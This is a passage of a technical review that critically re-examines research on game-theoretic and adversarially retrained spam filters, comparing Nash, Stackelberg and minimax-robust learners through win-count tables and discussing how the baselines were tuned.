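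The ranking on malware was the same as on spam. Under attack, the SVM for invariances and the randomised learner were significantly more robust than the standard SVM and the Nash SVM, but without an attack they detected slightly less malware. On images of handwritten digits, included mainly for illustration, the Nash SVM beat the standard SVM. The article concludes that most of the secure classifiers still outperform classical techniques when the attacker doesn't play the equilibrium. The ordinary Nash SVM did so on the digits but not on the spam or malware.

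Rota Bulò and colleagues also question the condition that makes the Nash equilibrium unique. A learner can always satisfy it by raising its own regularisation or the sender's change penalty. But more regularisation makes the classifier fit the data more loosely, and a higher penalty leaves the simulated attacker with little power to change anything. Either change may leave the learner less prepared for a real attack. They did not enforce uniqueness in their experiments, and the randomised learner still performed well. This makes the uniqueness theorem less important in practice and weakens the argument that playing the equilibrium is rational for both sides.

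### When the learner misjudges the costs

The games so far penalize every word change equally. But a spammer loses little by padding a message with extra words, and earns nothing from an advertisement without its link. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave different changes different penalties and tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong ones.

Their game is of the Stackelberg type. The learner publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each user's input. The users see it and may alter their input, and they do so only if the change gets them accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to them, which the model sets at 2. For the experiment, the cost of moving from x to y is

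c(x, y) = max(0, α·(y − x))

where the vector α contains one coefficient per feature. Removing links, phone numbers or email addresses costs 1 per standard deviation, and so does gaining followers. Adding words costs only 0.1. Hardt and colleagues describe these values as "rather arbitrary" and make no claim to realism.

With this cost function, the learner's best classifier accepts an input if α·x is at least some threshold t. Only movement in the direction of α has a cost for the user, so any other rule gives the same result as one of this form once the users have responded. The training data therefore determine only the threshold, and all the weights come from the assumed costs. If the cost function is wrong, the weights are wrong too, which makes this a harder case than a misjudged change penalty.

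The threshold is also higher than it would be without gaming. A user is willing to raise α·x by almost 2 to be accepted, so the learner adds 2 to the value that best separates the unaltered inputs. If that value is 1, the threshold becomes 3. A spammer who starts at 0.5 would need to raise α·x by 2.5 and gives up, while an honest reviewer who starts at 1.5 raises it by 1.5 and is accepted. The decisions are the same as those a threshold of 1 would give on unaltered inputs. But this works only if honest users alter their inputs too. A reviewer who starts at 1.5 and posts her review unaltered is below the threshold and is rejected.

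The cost formula also lets savings on one feature offset the cost of changing another, because it adds up all the changes before cutting off at zero. A spammer can therefore offset the cost of removing links by losing followers, which in reality would only make things worse for him.

The data come from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about restaurants, shops and other places. They comprise 7,076 tips, half of them labelled as spam, and the experimenters kept the 15 most informative of 60 features. The baseline is a linear SVM that ignores gaming. The experimenters then made the learner's cost function wrong in two ways. They added random noise to the coefficients, so that the learner works with a vector α′ that points in a different direction from α. They also gave the users a true cost with an extra term that the learner doesn't know about:

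c_true(x, y) = (1 − ε) · max(0, α·(y − x)) + ε · ‖x − y‖²

The users always respond optimally to the classifier under this true cost.

In one comparison, Hardt and colleagues fix the angle between α and α′ at about 23 degrees (a sine of 0.394) and vary ε and the amount of gaming. In another, they fix the amount of gaming and vary the angle. They report that their classifier beats the SVM as soon as there is a small amount of gaming, even with considerable errors in the assumed costs. They show the results as curves and give no accuracies in the text.

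The error in the assumed costs was fairly small, since the two directions are 23 degrees apart and still have a cosine of 0.92. Random noise also spreads the error over all fifteen features, so it is unlikely to reproduce a single large mistake, such as treating links as hard to remove when spammers have learned to do without them.

The experiment does not test a wrong guess about the amount of gaming either, although the article lists this among the errors it allows for. It varies the amount by multiplying the true and the assumed costs by the same factor, so the learner always has the correct value for how far users are willing to go and can set its threshold accordingly. In the games of Brückner and colleagues, this would correspond to training with the correct change penalty, which a mail provider does not know.

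Hardt and colleagues also built hybrids by mixing the cost vector with the weights β of the trained SVM:

α″ = (1 − γ)α′ + γβ

At γ = 1 the weights do not depend on the costs, and the classifier is the standard SVM with its threshold shifted to allow for gaming. The experiments on email leave out this baseline. The article plots it along with γ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and reports that the hybrids often combine good accuracy with resistance to gaming. It does not separately discuss how much of the improvement over the plain SVM comes from the shifted threshold alone.

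### Retraining on rewritten spam

A learner can also prepare for rewriting without solving a game exactly. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, train an ordinary classifier, let a simulated sender rewrite the training spam to get past it, add the versions that succeed to the training set, and train again. They stop when the sender produces nothing new, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. Legitimate mail stays unaltered, unlike in the Nash and Stackelberg games.

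When retraining stops, the training set already contains every rewritten email that the sender would use against the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss on those emails, plus the loss on all the versions from earlier rounds, so it is at least as large as the loss the sender would inflict. A low training loss therefore guarantees that the classifier withstands this sender, at least on the training emails. The guarantee requires the simulated sender to find the best possible rewriting. For cases where the sender may not find it, Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds with high probability.

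Li and Vorobeychik's earlier method, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), treats spam filtering as a Stackelberg game. Some senders in this line of work can easily replace a word with an equivalent one, so a filter gains little by blocking a single spelling or synonym. The method optimises the learner's loss under attack directly, as one large problem, but it can handle only about 10 to 30 features. In a comparison on emails from the Enron corpus with 30 binary features, retraining achieved nearly the same F-measure in far less time, and a standard SVM was much more fragile than either. A test with 30 words is weak evidence about filters with several hundred thousand, but it suggests that retraining loses little by skipping the exact solution.

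The larger tests use 2,000 word features from Enron and compare logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network, each with and without retraining. A parameter λ sets the simulated sender's penalty for changing an email, so a small λ means a strong attack. The ordinary classifiers deteriorate badly when λ is small, while the retrained ones keep very high accuracy, precision and recall at almost every value of λ. The results are again reported as curves. These main tests use the same simulated sender in training and testing, which makes them comparable to the "rewriting" columns in the table above.

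Li and colleagues also say that when nobody attacks, retraining is never significantly worse than standard training and is sometimes better. That would be an important difference from the Nash-trained learners, which lost up to 0.033 against a passive sender. However, the curves that accompany the claim are for handwritten digits, not email. Retraining also adds many spam emails to the training set and no legitimate ones, which gives spam more weight and should make the classifier flag more mail. Weighting spam more heavily in standard training would have a similar effect, but the tests do not include this baseline.

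#### Senders with a different cost function

In a supplement, Li and colleagues retrain the classifier on the assumption that the sender's cost grows exponentially with the distance between the original and the altered email, while the actual cost grows with the square of the distance. They report that the classifier still withstands the attack on the Enron data.

This error is mild because both cost functions depend only on how far an email moves. For any given distance, both senders prefer the same changes, and they differ only in how far they move the email. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, both would move it along the weight vector, as the sender in the Nash game does. The learner has retrained against many different distances, so it has probably trained on changes close to those the other sender will make.

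A more demanding variant gives the sender a cost function based on equivalent words, while the learner still assumes the exponential one. The sender's function penalizes some word substitutions much less than the learner assumes, so the sender may choose different words, not just more or fewer. Li and colleagues plot this case and describe their method in general as robust to a misspecified cost function, but they do not discuss this variant separately or quantify any loss.

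#### People instead of equations

The attacker model least like an optimising sender comes from an experiment with human subjects. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik asked people to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter, then used machine learning to model how they did it. Li and colleagues replaced the simulated sender with this model, retrained an SVM against it for up to ten rounds, and tested the result on the emails the subjects had submitted.

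The retrained SVM caught more of these emails than the standard one. It also did better on the Enron data when the model of human behaviour generated the attack. The first test had the advantage of using emails written by real people, but they were variants of only ten originals. The model used to retrain the SVM also came from the same experiment, so the training drew on information about these subjects' habits that a provider would not have about a new spammer.

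The subjects were far less effective than the optimising attackers in the other tests. Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk of evasion in many settings. As in the break-even calculation, the protection from equilibrium training is worth less if senders rewrite their messages clumsily or seldom. However, the subjects were not professional spammers and had neither a spammer's tools nor a spammer's financial incentive.

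### Senders whose aims the learner does not know

Instead of guessing one cost function, the defender can allow for several types of attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) studies a game in which each type has its own gains from getting through and losses from detection. The defender knows how likely each type is, but not which one it faces. At equilibrium, it chooses at random among classifiers that apply different thresholds to a function of the attackers' payoffs.

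In this game, the defender loses what an attacker gains, plus a loss from false alarms that the attacker cannot influence. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore also maximises its lowest possible average gain, so equilibrium and minimax play are largely the same. This strategy protects the defender against attackers of the listed types who play badly or unpredictably, but not against a type left off the list. The simulations, which include credit-card fraud, show how such a defence works under the stated payoffs, but not whether spammers have payoffs like these.

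Work from 2025 and 2026 continues to treat the attacker's costs as a weak point. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still describes an "idealised best response" as the typical way to model manipulation. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops the assumption that the costs are known and fixed. In its model, a firm's first decision affects how much it later costs people to manipulate their data, and the firm plans for a range of possible effects.

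*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) examines a more serious error than the noise in the Apontador experiment, a reversal of which features are easier to change. It compares a classifier that uses a causal feature with one that uses a "spurious" feature, which is only correlated with what the classifier is meant to detect. The spurious classifier remained accurate as long as its feature was the harder of the two to alter. When that feature became the easier one, people altered it more, it became a poor indicator, and the classifier made significant errors. In spam filtering, such a feature would be a word or format that senders once found hard to give up but can now replace easily.

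Other recent work improves the computation without changing the model of the attacker. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses the difficulty of finding the best solution to a Stackelberg game. It compares how close the values reached by different algorithms are, in some cases on a data set about blog posts. A more exact solution helps a learner whose model of the attacker is right, but has no particular advantage if that model is wrong.

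*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies its method to spam, using the TREC 2006, TREC 2007, Enron and LingSpam collections, which together contain about 150,000 emails. The sender again wants every email to pass as legitimate. "Pessimistic" refers to the usual assumption that when several responses are equally good for the sender, the sender picks the one that is worst for the learner.

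## The original tests on time-ordered email, 2009 to 2015

Mail that arrived after training is a harder test than a simulated attack, because nobody chose its changes to fit the model's equations. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, then at the University of Potsdam, ran the first such tests on equilibrium-trained learners, starting with a spam-filtering case study in the 2009 paper that introduced Nash training. They extended the evaluation in the 2011 Stackelberg paper and in both versions of the later Nash paper, the 2011 preprint and the 2012 journal article. Brückner's 2012 thesis repeats most of these experiments, with some different results.

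### Eighty comparisons for each pair of methods

The 2011 and 2012 tests follow the protocol described earlier, with 20 draws of 400 emails from the oldest 4,000 and 20 later test periods. For the Nash experiments, however, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer describe training on the oldest 2,000 emails and choosing parameters on the next 2,000.

In each period, a paired t-test compares two methods across the 20 draws, pairing classifiers trained on the same 400 emails. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the method with the higher F-measure gets a win. Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 tests for every pair of methods, so a win count of 69:6 leaves 5 tests without a significant difference. Two equally good methods would still produce about four significant results by chance. The counts measure how consistently one method leads but not by how much, since a significant lead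 of 0.002 counts the same as one of 0.05.

The periods differ greatly in length. If the emails arrived at a steady rate, a period would last about four months in the Mailinglist collection, twelve weeks in the Private collection, seven weeks in the service provider's collection (ESP) and four days in TREC 2007.

The design favours any learner that flags more mail, because the training samples are half spam, while Brückner gives the share of spam in the collections as 65% to 77%. A logistic regression trained on a balanced sample underestimates how likely later emails are to be spam, even if nobody changes the emails they send. To correct for this, it would have to add between 0.6 and 1.2 to every score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail for these shares. Equilibrium training also pushes decisions towards "spam", though for a different reason, so it could raise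 the F-measure by making up for the mismatch in class shares.

### Stackelberg-trained learners

Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 experiments compare all three versions of the Stackelberg game, Nash logistic regression, two standard learners, and an SVM for invariances in which the adversary scales features. The table gives the wins and losses of the method in each row against the method in each column.

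| Method | SVM | Logistic regression | SVM for invariances | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM for invariances | 64:2 | 41:3 | – | 6:40 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 50:8 | 29:0 | 10:39 | 2:57 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54:6 | 48:6 | 23:20 | 17:33 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69:6 | 57:5 | 30:18 | 16:14 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 | – |

The logistic-loss Stackelberg learner clearly beats both standard learners. Its lead over the SVM for invariances is much weaker, because it loses 18 of the 80 comparisons and another 32 are not significant. It is effectively tied with Nash logistic regression, since 50 of those comparisons are not significant.

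Brückner and Scheffer point out that the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner is the only method with more wins than losses against every other. But Nash logistic regression has a better record than it does against each of the remaining methods. Across all comparisons, Nash logistic regression has 288 wins and 41 losses, while the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner has 243 wins and 62 losses. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the Stackelberg game's assumption that senders see the filter before they write.

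The minimax-robust baseline also beats the SVM, by 64:2, almost as clearly as the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner does, although its adversary has no interests of its own. A learner can evidently gain much of the advantage over an SVM by preparing for change, without knowing what senders want. But the kind of change matters. The worst-case Stackelberg learner also prepares for a malicious adversary, yet it loses 10:39 to the SVM for invariances. It uses the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, and its adversary moves emails through the feature space instead of scaling individual features.

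The result for linear loss is relevant to the threshold question because that game would change only the threshold if the classifier had a free intercept. Its learner beats logistic regression 48:6, compared with 57:5 for the more elaborate logistic game. The logistic game beats the linear one 23:10, with 47 periods undecided. A sender model that does little more than treat the two classes unequally therefore provides much of the gain over logistic regression.

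### Nash-trained learners, in the preprint and in the journal

Brückner and colleagues compared the two Nash-trained learners with the same standard learners in the preprint and the journal article, but changed the other baselines for the article.

| Opponent | Nash logistic regression | Nash SVM | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 57:8 | 65:2 | Both versions |
| Logistic regression | 59:5 | 71:2 | Both versions |
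| SVM with trigonometric loss | 70:2 | 74:2 | Journal |
| FDROP | 22:4 | 24:3 | Preprint |
| SVM for invariances, feature removal | 57:5 | 57:3 | Journal |

The Nash SVM is the best method in both versions, although it beats Nash logistic regression by only 30:22. The trigonometric loss can't explain its success, because an SVM that uses this loss without a game is the worst method in the article, losing 0:53 to the ordinary SVM and 5:49 to logistic regression. The threshold could still explain the success, because this baseline's training includes no adjustment towards spam either.

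The two versions of the paper differ widely on how Nash training compares with minimax-robust training. The Nash SVM wins 24 of its 80 comparisons with FDROP, the baseline in one version, and 57 of 80 with the SVM for invariances, the baseline in the other. The number of comparisons without a significant difference falls from 53 to 20. Yet the two baselines seem to prepare for the same attack. Both adversaries may remove up to 25 tokens from each spam email, and both versions report the same average number of deletions for them in every collection.

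Brückner and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it could be due to noise. A t-test compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from one training draw to the next, so a method with erratic results produces few significant differences even if it is much worse on average. FDROP's results fit this pattern, since 51 of its 80 comparisons with each of the two standard learners are undecided, compared with 30 and 32 for the SVM for invariances. The 24:3 count is therefore weak evidence that FDROP comes close to the Nash SVM, and the journal's 57:3 is evidence only about the baseline that replaced FDROP.

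Neither of these minimax-robust methods clearly beats a standard SVM. FDROP leads it 16:13, and the SVM for invariances with feature removal loses to it 20:30. In the Stackelberg paper, the version with feature scaling beat the standard SVM 64:2. A Nash-trained learner that beats the feature-removal version has therefore beaten a weaker opponent than the one in the Stackelberg experiments, at least judging by how each version did against the standard SVM in its own paper.

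Nash logistic regression beats standard logistic regression by a large margin in both papers, but the scores differ. On the same four collections, it wins 72 to 0 in the Stackelberg paper and 59 to 5 in the Nash paper.

### The thesis changes the baselines

Brückner's thesis repeats the Stackelberg comparison and again describes tuning by cross-validation on the training sample. The counts among the three Stackelberg learners are identical to those of 2011, but the results that involve a baseline differ.

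| Comparison | Stackelberg paper, 2011 | Thesis, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression against SVM | 44:6 | 2:40 |
| Logistic-loss Stackelberg against SVM | 69:6 | 63:5 |
| Logistic-loss Stackelberg against logistic regression | 57:5 | 68:5 |
| Logistic-loss Stackelberg against SVM for invariances | 30:18 | 56:1 |
| Linear-loss Stackelberg against SVM for invariances | 23:20 | 40:5 |
| Worst-case Stackelberg against SVM for invariances | 10:39 | 36:24 |

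The method changes in the last three rows, because the thesis uses the SVM for invariances with feature removal. It does not change in the first row, yet logistic regression beats the SVM by a wide margin in one publication and loses by a wide margin in the other, with the same collections and stated protocol. The counts among the SVM, logistic regression and the SVM for invariances are identical in the thesis and the Nash article, so the thesis's baseline results probably come from the Nash experiments, where the parameters were chosen differently.

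A change in how the experimenters set up two ordinary classifiers was enough to reverse the count between them from 44:6 to 2:40, so the setup alone could also produce a count as large as 57:5 for an equilibrium-trained learner. However, the logistic-loss learner beats both standard learners in both publications, whichever of the two is stronger, so the finding doesn't depend on a single weak baseline.

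The comparison with minimax-robust training is less reliable. In the 2011 results, the Stackelberg learner with logistic loss does somewhat better than a good minimax-robust method, and the one with linear loss does about as well. In the thesis, both do far better than the minimax-robust method. The results differ mainly because the thesis tests a minimax-robust method that uses feature removal instead of feature scaling. It gives no result for the feature-scaling version, which had done well in 2011.

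### Where the learners separate

The win counts combine all four collections. The publications show results for individual collections only as curves of the F-measure over time, so the size of the gains is harder to establish than their direction.

A filter that blocked every email would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of spam. With 65% to 77% spam, its F-measure would be between 0.79 and 0.87, though the share in a single period may differ from the average. The journal article plots the curves for the provider's mail on a scale from 0.76 to 0.94, so a filter that blocks everything could reach scores in the lower half of that scale. A gain in F-measure on this collection does not necessarily mean that the filter has become better at telling spam from legitimate mail.

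Brückner and colleagues report that both Nash-trained learners have their clearest advantage on ESP, the provider's mail. The Stackelberg learner with linear loss does slightly better than the one with logistic loss. This collection gives the most favourable evidence in the series because it is the most realistic of the four. If the gain on later mail is real, the mail must have changed enough over those three years to outweigh the loss that Nash training caused on this collection when the simulated sender was passive.

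**Mailinglist.** The equilibrium-trained learners again beat the standard ones, but this time the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner does better than the linear-loss version. The F-measures are higher than on the provider's mail, plotted on a scale from 0.87 to 0.99 over a test period of about seven years. The spam and legitimate mail came from separate sources, and lasting differences between those sources may have kept the task easy.

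The game-based learners also outperform the standard ones on Private, a collection of the experimenters' own mail. The journal's scale for this collection is the widest of the four, from 0.64 to 0.97. The collection includes many newsletters, whose senders, unlike most private correspondents, have a reason to adapt their wording to filters.

On the TREC 2007 collection, the curves lie close together, on a scale from 0.93 to 0.99. The Nash paper reports a slight advantage for the Nash SVM. The Stackelberg paper reports one for Nash logistic regression and the Stackelberg learners with linear and logistic loss, while the thesis reports one for the logistic and worst-case versions. All three attribute the small differences to there being almost no drift over three months, and both papers add that the game-based models have no significant advantage here.

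The win counts are hard to reconcile with that last statement. The other three collections have 60 periods between them. Even if the Nash SVM won every one of those against the SVM, its total of 65 wins would require at least 5 more in TREC 2007. Its 71 wins against logistic regression require at least 11 out of TREC's 20 periods. In the Stackelberg paper, the 72 wins of Nash logistic regression over each standard learner require at least 12. (Other totals, such as the 57 wins of the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner over logistic regression, require none.)

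These wins may be tiny, because small differences can be statistically significant when all the classifiers perform well and vary little. But a consistent lead on mail that has hardly changed points to better regularisation or a better threshold, not to anticipating how spammers rewrite their messages. The Nash SVM also did slightly better than the standard SVM on unaltered TREC mail in the simulation. However, mail still drifts somewhat over three months, and spam campaigns can change within weeks.

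### More training mail, smaller gains

Both groups of experiments also vary the size of the training sample, from 50 to 3,200 emails, on the provider's collection. The Nash-trained learners and the Stackelberg learners with linear and logistic loss significantly outperform logistic regression and the SVM, especially on small samples, but the worst-case Stackelberg learner does not. The gap narrows as the samples grow, and Brückner and colleagues conclude that Nash training helps most with small to medium samples.

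This limits the practical value of the method, since a mail provider can usually collect far more than 400 labelled emails. It also suggests that the gain came at least partly from stronger regularisation, which helps most when a classifier has few examples and many words to learn from. A gain that came purely from anticipating how senders will rewrite their messages in two years' time should not disappear with a larger sample, because additional old emails contain little information about those changes.

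The argument is not conclusive, because with a larger sample the standard learner also learns more of the words that mark spam and depends less on any one of them. If senders drop a few words, the filter can still use the others. The standard learner would then become more robust to rewriting without equilibrium training, and the gap would narrow for a reason that does involve the senders.

The proportion of spam in the samples may also have helped narrow the gap. A balanced sample of 3,200 emails needs 1,600 legitimate ones, but at 65% to 77% spam, the oldest 4,000 emails would contain only about 920 to 1,400. Unless the early mail had an unusual composition, the largest samples must have come from a longer period or contained more spam than legitimate mail, and the papers do not specify which. If the samples contained more spam, the standard learner's threshold would have suited the later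 mail better.

### Running time

The Nash-trained learners took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding standard learners because training them involves many more unknowns. Standard training looks for one weight vector, while the Nash game also requires finding an altered version of every training email. After compression, each email consists of as many numbers as there are training emails, so 400 emails add 160,000 unknowns and 3,200 emails add more than ten million.

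Brückner and colleagues tried two algorithms. The first, which comes from the 2009 paper by Brückner and Scheffer, computes each player's best reply to the other's current move. It then shifts both moves part of the way towards those replies, halving the step until the players have sufficiently less to gain from moving alone. It needs only a few rounds, but each round involves solving several optimisation problems. The second algorithm avoids these nested problems but often needs several thousand rounds. The experiments did not settle which is faster.

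The Stackelberg game needs only one number per email to describe the sender's changes, because the sender's best response moves each email along the weight vector. Finding those numbers and the weights together still takes a lot of computation. Brückner and Scheffer found that the linear-loss version was clearly the most efficient of the games, as one would expect given its simple formula for the sender's response. As the sample grew, the games' computational disadvantage increased and their advantage in F-measure shrank.

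In *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent*, Großhans and Scheffer (2015) tried to speed up training. Their procedures divide the work into batches, run a single iteration of gradient descent on the batches in parallel, and then combine the results. The computers spend little time waiting for one another. This makes training on large samples faster, but equilibrium training had helped least on large samples in the earlier experiments.

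### How much the modelled sender rewrites

In the 2009 paper, Brückner and Scheffer considered it appropriate for spam filtering to forbid any alteration of legitimate mail. The later games lift this restriction, and the experimenters checked whether the modelled sender would leave legitimate mail alone anyway. It nearly does. At the Nash equilibrium it adds and deletes at most 1.7 words per legitimate email on average, in any of the four collections. Most changes affect spam:

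| Collection | Nash logistic regression: added / deleted | Nash SVM: added / deleted | SVM for invariances: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 22.5 / 31.2 | 17.9 / 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Mailinglist | 8.6 / 10.9 | 6.9 / 8.4 | 23.9 |
| Private | 24.3 / 11.2 | 15.6 / 7.3 | 24.2 |
| TREC 2007 | 15.0 / 11.4 | 11.1 / 8.4 | 24.7 |

The minimax-robust adversary makes nearly all of its 25 permitted deletions in every collection, because deletions carry no penalty. The Nash sender stops when the penalty for further changes would outweigh the gain, so its changes vary between collections. On the provider's mail it deletes more words than it adds, while on the Private collection it adds more than twice as many as it deletes.

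Brückner attributes this variation to the learner's regularisation, which the experimenters tuned separately for each collection. It does not come from differences in spammers' observed behaviour, since the change penalty is the same for all collections. The number of words changed also does not rise with the time span. For Nash logistic regression, the modelled sender changes about 26 words per spam email in TREC 2007, where the mail hardly drifted, and about 20 in the Mailinglist collection, which covers seven years.

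In the logistic-loss Stackelberg game, rewriting declines slowly as the change penalty rises to 64, where the sender still adds 7.1 words per spam email. Above 64, the decline is closer to proportional. At a penalty of 256 the sender adds 2.4 words and deletes 2.8, and at 1,024 it changes fewer than two words in total. At penalties of 64 and above, the changes to legitimate mail round to zero.

These figures confirm that the games behave as designed, but not that the modelled sender resembles a real one. Neither the Nash nor the Stackelberg paper compares the words its modelled sender adds and deletes with the words that appeared in or disappeared from later spam, though the collections would have allowed it.

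## How the baselines were tuned and the gains counted

Every win count compares two classifiers, and both depend on settings the experimenters chose. An equilibrium-trained learner has two main settings, the change penalty ρ₊₁ and its own regularisation ρ₋₁, while a standard learner has only ρ₋₁. If the experimenters chose a poor ρ₋₁ for the standard learner, equilibrium training would appear to help even if no sender changed anything. The Stackelberg and Nash experiments used different methods to choose these settings, and neither method could show how much senders would rewrite.

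### Cross-validation on 400 emails

For the Stackelberg experiments, Brückner and Scheffer used five-fold cross-validation, separately for each method and each of the 20 training samples:

1. Draw 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000.
2. Divide these 400 emails into five parts of 80.
3. For each candidate setting, train on four parts and test on the fifth, and rotate until every part has served once as the test.
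4. Keep the setting with the best average result and train the final classifier with it.

They don't list the candidate settings or say which measure they used to choose the best result. Brückner describes the same procedure in his thesis and says it covered both ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁.

Cross-validation is a normal way to choose ρ₋₁, but it is hard to see how it could work for ρ₊₁. The 80 test emails come from the same short period as the other 320 (about 25 days for the service provider's mail, if it arrived at a steady rate), and nobody has rewritten them in response to the classifier. A learner trained to withstand rewriting should do slightly worse on such emails than one that isn't. Cross-validation should therefore favour a very high ρ₊₁, at which the data generator changes nothing.

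Cross-validation evidently did not switch the game off in most draws. At a very high ρ₊₁, the logistic-loss Stackelberg learner is just logistic regression, since it has the same loss and regulariser. If cross-validation had usually chosen such a value, the two methods would have tied, provided they had the same candidates for ρ₋₁. Instead, the Stackelberg learner won 57:5.

One possible reason is that the candidate list contained no very high values. Another is chance. With 400 emails and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, so cross-validation can't reliably separate settings that differ by a few tenths of a point. Testing every setting on the same emails removes only some of this noise. If the results hardly depended on ρ₊₁, the value chosen for it would have varied more or less at random from draw to draw.

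It is also possible that the game did help on unaltered mail. A lower ρ₊₁ shrinks the weights and tilts the classifier towards "spam". The classifiers have no intercept, so a standard learner cannot directly tilt the same way. If zero is a poor threshold, a learner with an adjustable tilt will do better in cross-validation, whatever spammers do. The resulting classifier might also do better on later mail, but so might a standard learner with an intercept. The selected values of ρ₊₁ would help decide between these explanations, but Brückner and Scheffer did not publish them.

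### A hold-out set from the following weeks

In the preprint on the Nash game, Brückner and colleagues write that tuning the two parameters properly would require labelled mail that senders have already altered. They tried to approximate this by tuning on emails newer than the training emails.

They used the oldest 2,000 emails of each collection for training, the next 2,000 as a hold-out set for tuning, and all later emails for testing. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the training set and 400 emails from the hold-out set. They trained the Nash learners with many combinations of ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ and looked for the one that gave the 400 hold-out emails the highest likelihood, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to their true labels. For comparison, they also determined which combination gave the highest F-measure on the test emails,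 but they did not use it in later experiments.

This worked for ρ₋₁ but not for ρ₊₁, the change penalty, which had almost no effect on the F-measure on the hold-out mail. The hold-out results therefore gave no basis for choosing its value. Brückner and colleagues conclude that ρ₊₁ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or additional knowledge about the senders. Even the most recent training emails were too different from the test mail.

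This is unsurprising, because a hold-out set that begins immediately after the training mail contains little of the change that ρ₊₁ is supposed to describe. At a steady rate, 2,000 emails cover about twelve days of the provider's mail, six weeks of the Mailinglist collection, a month of the Private collection and less than three days of TREC 2007. The provider's test mail spans almost three years.

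For all later experiments and all four collections, they therefore fixed ρ₊₁ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and at 2 for the Nash SVM. They explain that the Nash models generally did best on the hold-out mail with these values across a wide range of ρ₋₁. But if ρ₊₁ hardly affects the hold-out results, small random differences may decide which value looks best. They used the same procedure to set the minimax-robust baseline's limit at 25 deleted words per spam email, as Brückner and colleagues also report in the journal version.

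The experimenters also plotted the F-measure on the test mail for several values of ρ₊₁, including 8, in the same figure as the hold-out results. Nothing suggests that this influenced their choice, and using one value for four collections left little room to tailor it to any of them. Still, the hold-out mail barely supports the choice, which would be more convincing if nobody had looked at the test mail before making it.

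Estimating ρ₋₁ was easier. Estimates from the hold-out mail were close to the best values for the test mail in all four collections, even when Brückner and colleagues "slightly overestimate" the parameter to allow for drift. It is unclear whether they deliberately raised it in the main comparison, or whether they adjusted the standard learners in the same way. This could matter because slightly more regularisation than recent mail seems to require may protect any classifier against drift.

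To satisfy the uniqueness condition, Nash logistic regression, with ρ₊₁ fixed at 8, also needs a ρ₋₁ of at least 0.125, and the Nash SVM, with ρ₊₁ fixed at 2, needs more than 0.5. If the experimenters enforced these limits, the Nash-trained learners had a minimum amount of regularisation that the standard learners did not. If they didn't, the Nash-trained learners may have reached one of several equilibria. The papers do not give the values of ρ₋₁ behind the win counts. In a separate measurement of how many words the sender changes, Brückner and colleagues set ρ₋₁ to 1/n, which is 0.0025 for 400 emails. At ρ₊₁ = 8, the product of the two parameters is then 0.02, a fiftieth of what the condition requires, but their convergence tests had found consistent agreement only for violations up to a factor of 4.

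### Two baselines that change places

The two sets of experiments rank the standard learners differently. The SVM loses to logistic regression 6:44 in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg paper but beats it 40:2 in the Nash preprint, the journal article and the thesis. The 40:2 result is not a later correction, since the preprint is dated 11 August 2011 and the Stackelberg paper appeared at a conference that began ten days later. The collections are the same, down to the number of distinct tokens, and in both descriptions the test mail is everything after the first 4,000 emails. The stated differences are all in training and tuning.

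| | Stackelberg paper | Nash papers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails available for training | Oldest 4,000 | Oldest 2,000 |
| Emails used for tuning | The 400 training emails | 400 from the next 2,000 |
| Criterion for tuning | Not stated | Likelihood |
| SVM against logistic regression | 6:44 | 40:2 |

The different training portions are an unlikely cause. They affect both classifiers, and on the provider's mail they change the average age of the training emails by only about six days, while the test mail spans three years. The choice of tuning emails could matter more. Tuning on slightly newer mail may lead to stronger regularisation than tuning on mail from the same days as the training emails, and this may affect one classifier more than the other.

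The tuning criterion is the most plausible cause. Logistic regression outputs probabilities, so it has a natural likelihood. An SVM does not, and the Nash papers don't explain how the experimenters calculated one for it. Likelihood also measures something different from the F-measure. If a classifier gives an email's true label a probability of 1%, the email adds 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood, whereas a probability of 40% adds only 0.9. The F-measure counts each as one mistake. Tuning by likelihood therefore favors settings that avoid confident mistakes, which may not be the settings that make the fewest mistakes.

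A small effect would be enough. With 20 paired differences, a method wins under a t-test at the 5% level if its average lead is at least 0.47 times the standard deviation of the differences. If this standard deviation is 0.01, a lead of 0.005 counts as a win. A change in tuning that moved logistic regression from 0.005 above the SVM to 0.005 below it in every period could turn 80 wins into 80 losses.

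If both classifiers had performed as well as their training emails allowed in both sets of experiments, they should have finished in the same order each time, apart from the small effect of the different training portions. At least one of them was therefore probably below its best in at least one set, but which one, and by how much, cannot be determined from the counts. A win against "logistic regression" or "the SVM" therefore applies only to the version tested, and better tuning of the standard learner might have removed part of the lead.

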